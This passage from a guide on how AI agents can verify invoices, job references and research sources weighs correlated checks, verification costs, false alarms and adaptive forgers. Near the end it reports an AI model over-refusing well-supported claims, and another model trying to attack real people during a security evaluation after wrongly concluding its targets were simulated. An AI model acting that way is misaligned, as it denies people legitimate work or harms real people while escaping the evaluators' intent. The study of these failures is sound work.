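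The agent should therefore group checks that examine the same trace, count only the strongest result in each group, and multiply those results together. The groups will still be somewhat dependent, since a forger who is careful about fonts is probably careful about dates too.

Asking several AI models for their opinion has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only about two independent votes:

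9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The gap may be smaller for clear-cut questions, because the sample deliberately included many on which people disagree. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

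*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes an extreme case of two checkers missing the same defects. The researchers put one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, into each of 24 dossiers about work on computer networks. Two small models accepted all 24, so the second model's approval was no extra evidence that a dossier was sound. A rule-based program rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for exactly those defects.

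### What each check stops and misses

Checks are most useful together when they miss different forgers:

| Check | What the agent needs | Cost | Forger it stops | Forger it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File structure | The original file and a tool to read it | Seconds | Somebody who edits a PDF carelessly | Somebody who saves the file afresh or writes a new one |
| Image detector | A sharp image and a threshold tuned on the company's documents | Seconds, plus the tuning | Somebody who pastes into a scan or generates a whole picture | Somebody who changes one number with a current image model |
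| Issuer's habits | Genuine past documents | Seconds, plus upkeep | A stranger who copies only the appearance | Somebody who has studied real invoices, or an insider |
| Dates, sums and identifiers | Text, records and code | Seconds | Somebody who makes a mistake | Somebody who runs the same checks first |
| Digital signature | The signed file and the supplier's usual certificate | Seconds | Anyone without the private key | Anyone who can use the signing system |
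| Custody | Logs of arrivals and changes | Little, once software keeps the logs | Somebody who plants a file in a company folder | Somebody who writes from the supplier's mailbox |
| Source's record | A history of correct and false statements | Little, but slow to build | A source with a history of false reports | Somebody who borrows a good name |
| Counting origins | Search, links and dates | Minutes | Somebody who repeats one claim in many places | Somebody who builds sites with no visible connection |
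| Payee check | The account name from the contract | Seconds | Somebody who uses another person's account | Somebody with an account in a nearly identical name |
| Call to the issuer | A number the company already had, and a person | Minutes to days | Anyone who can't control the answer | A dishonest employee of the issuer |

The costs apply only if the agent has the material the checks need. Without a reference set, the program built by El Jakani and colleagues flagged every genuine file. Zhao and colleagues found no image detector that worked reliably without tuning.

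A criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox can pass most of the checks in the table. The best defences in that case are the payee check and the call, and both are quick.

Authenticity checks do not catch a genuine supplier that overcharges. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, describes a seller with the correct domain and payment address that delivers a real service but charges 30% more than its listed price. Six of the benchmark's 20 classes are of this kind. To catch these cases, the agent has to compare the price charged with the contract or the seller's price list.

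### How much checking is worthwhile

The right amount of checking depends on the action as well as the document. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. The agent can send routine printed papers there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The paper is about agents' memories, but the same reasoning works for documents.

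For the invoice, let *p* be the chance of forgery, *L* the loss if the company pays a criminal, *D* the cost of holding the payment and *C* the cost of a call. The agent can compare three expected costs:

pay now: *p* × *L*

hold the payment: *D*

call first: *C* + *D* × (chance that the supplier denies the invoice) + *L* × (chance that it is forged and the supplier still confirms it)

If a call costs £15 and holding the payment costs £200 in late fees and staff time, the limits are:

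| Result of the first check | Pay without a call if the loss would be below | One call is not enough if the loss would be above |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | £16,400 | £17 million |
| Flag | £430 | £226,000 |

The call is worthwhile even for a £4,800 invoice that passed the first check, because the new account would also go into the supplier file and receive later payments. If the company pays £4,800 every two weeks and the supplier takes three months to complain, the criminal gets £28,800. Businesses got back 38% of their losses from invoice fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance, so the company might lose about £18,000.

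Above the upper limit, the small risk that remains after a confirmation costs about as much as holding the payment, so the agent needs a second independent check, such as a payee check. Wang and colleagues note that two checks may be worth running together even if neither could change the decision alone. In one of their tests, a program carried out 17% of the safe actions when it considered only one check at a time, and all of them when it could plan two checks ahead. Neither version did anything harmful.

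They also note that a check is useful only if it can change what the agent does next. If the company always telephones about a new account, running an image detector first wastes time unless a flag would make the caller ask more questions.

Wang and colleagues tested a program based on this reasoning on simulated phone tasks, such as sending messages and changing settings. It let through no harmful actions, while running every check let them through in 24% of cases and running no checks did so in 67%. However, the program acted in only 44% of cases, and on a second set of tasks it let through harmful actions in 7.9% of cases.

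Whether the company can undo the action also matters. In Britain, personal account holders recovered 71% of their losses from invoice fraud, a far larger share than businesses did. Seers, a Reuters reporter, writes that Britain is the only country that requires banks to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000. On the payment systems that *Agentic Commerce Bench* measured, nobody can reverse a payment once it settles. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before irreversible actions because an agent can retry an action that a check wrongly blocked. The paper is about agents' own mistakes, not forgery, and a delay can do harm, for instance if it makes a job applicant miss a deadline.

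The agent should also ask who would gain if it believed each statement. A letter in which a supplier lowers its prices deserves little suspicion because a forger would rarely benefit from it. A new account number benefits whoever controls the account, so it needs confirmation even when the rest of the invoice is clearly correct.

### Five possible outcomes

The agent can act, act with a stated doubt, confirm first, pass the matter to a person, or decline. A single document may need more than one of these because its statements have different support:

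| Outcome | Invoice with a new account | Job reference | Research source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Record the debt, which the purchase order supports | Accept employment dates that the employer has confirmed | Use a figure from the original data |
| Act with a stated doubt | Unsuitable, since the money goes regardless of the doubt | Shortlist the applicant and note that nobody has confirmed the letter | Give the figure and say that it has only one origin |
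| Confirm first | Before paying the new account | Before offering the job | Before a costly decision that depends on the figure |
| Pass to a person | The supplier denies the invoice or gives conflicting answers | The employer has no record of the applicant | Good sources conflict and a mistake would be serious |
| Decline | Two people at the supplier deny it | The supposed author denies writing it | The claim leads back only to a planted advertisement |

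For the invoice, the agent records the £4,800 debt, leaves the old account in the supplier file, runs the payee check and asks a colleague to call the supplier. If the name matches and the supplier confirms the account, the agent pays. If the supplier denies the invoice, the agent keeps the message and its headers as evidence, and the caller warns the supplier that somebody may be reading its email. The company still owes the money, so the caller should also ask which account to pay.

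The applicant usually supplies a job reference and gains from it, so calling the employer's switchboard is better than calling the mobile number in the letter. Many employers will confirm only dates and job titles, which leaves the praise in the letter unconfirmed, and even a genuine referee may exaggerate. Because a mistake could keep someone from getting a job, a person should make any decision to reject the applicant, and they should have a chance to explain.

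A research agent can more often act on doubtful material, because people can correct a draft before anyone relies on it. The agent should state its doubt specifically enough that the reader knows what to check, as in "This figure comes from one trade group's survey, and I found no other origin" rather than "this may be inaccurate." It should store this note in a fixed field so that later summaries include it.

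### The cost of false suspicion

In the invoice example, the first check flags about 12 genuine invoices for every forgery. A large supplier may barely notice a two-day delay, but a small one may need the money for wages. An accusation can do more lasting damage. When there is a 7% chance that an invoice is forged, the agent should therefore write "We need to confirm this account before we pay" rather than tell the supplier that the invoice looks forged.

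Unusual details in genuine documents can look like evidence of fraud. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, a reviewer became suspicious because amounts on a tax form seemed to lack their first digits, but they were amounts of less than a dollar and looked the same in the original. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) reports that its PDF checker rated an unaltered letter as a "moderate" risk, mainly because the file lacked an optional block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write.

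These errors are likely to affect poor and foreign issuers more. Millet and colleagues' checker gives a file the maximum risk score as soon as its metadata names a program on a high-risk list. If that list includes the free online editor that a small clinic uses, every genuine letter from the clinic will count as a forgery. A foreign supplier may write dates in a different order, spell its name in two ways or have no entry in any online register.

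Suppose the first check flags 40% of genuine invoices from such suppliers instead of 5%. Its likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 2, and a flagged invoice has only a 1% chance of being a forgery. A company should therefore measure the false alarm rate separately for these suppliers. It can't exempt them from checks, because criminals would then pose as small foreign firms. But it can ignore the uninformative flag and go straight to a call or a payee check.

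An overly cautious agent can look safe in tests that count only harmful mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, avoided every weak claim in Jiao and colleagues' main test but also turned down about a fifth of the well-supported ones. Wang and colleagues report how often their program acts, because otherwise a program that refused everything could appear perfectly safe.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so doubt about a document can become doubt that the situation is real. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran replications, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which the model frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

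### When forgers know the checks

El Jakani and colleagues describe four levels of forger. The first leaves traces of editing, the second restores the metadata, the third matches everything the checker tests for, and the fourth recreates the document with the issuer's own software. Their program reliably stops only the first two, so publishing its rules helps forgers reach the third level.

When forgers adapt to a check, it catches fewer forgeries but raises just as many false alarms. If three-quarters of the forgers the first check used to catch learn to avoid it, it will flag 20% of forgeries instead of 80%. It will still flag 5% of genuine invoices, so the company will investigate about 50 genuine invoices for every forgery it finds, and a flagged invoice will have only a 2% chance of being forged. The company should keep measuring the catch rate with new test forgeries and drop a check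 that catches too few to justify its false alarms.

Criminals can also switch to a different fraud. Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, reports that redirection and impersonation scams fell from more than half of British losses from authorised payments in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025, while losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose 35% in a year to £437 million. In many of these growing scams, the victim means to pay the criminal, so the name on the account can match. This fits criminals moving away from frauds that banks had learned to stop, but the figures can't show whether the same people were behind both kinds of scam.

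A check keeps most of its value after publication if passing it requires something the forger doesn't control. Cryptographers design signatures to stay secure even when everyone knows the method, as long as the private key stays secret. Similarly, a criminal who knows about the payee check still needs an account in the supplier's name, and getting past the call still requires somebody at the supplier to lie. Checks on fonts, metadata, weekdays and wording lose more of their value, because the forger only has to copy or calculate the right answer.

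A company can tell everyone that it calls the supplier on a known number before changing the supplier's account, but it should keep its reference sets and thresholds private. Criminals who learn that it calls only about invoices above £16,400 will send one for £16,000. The company can also call about a random sample of smaller invoices, so that no amount is certain to escape a call.
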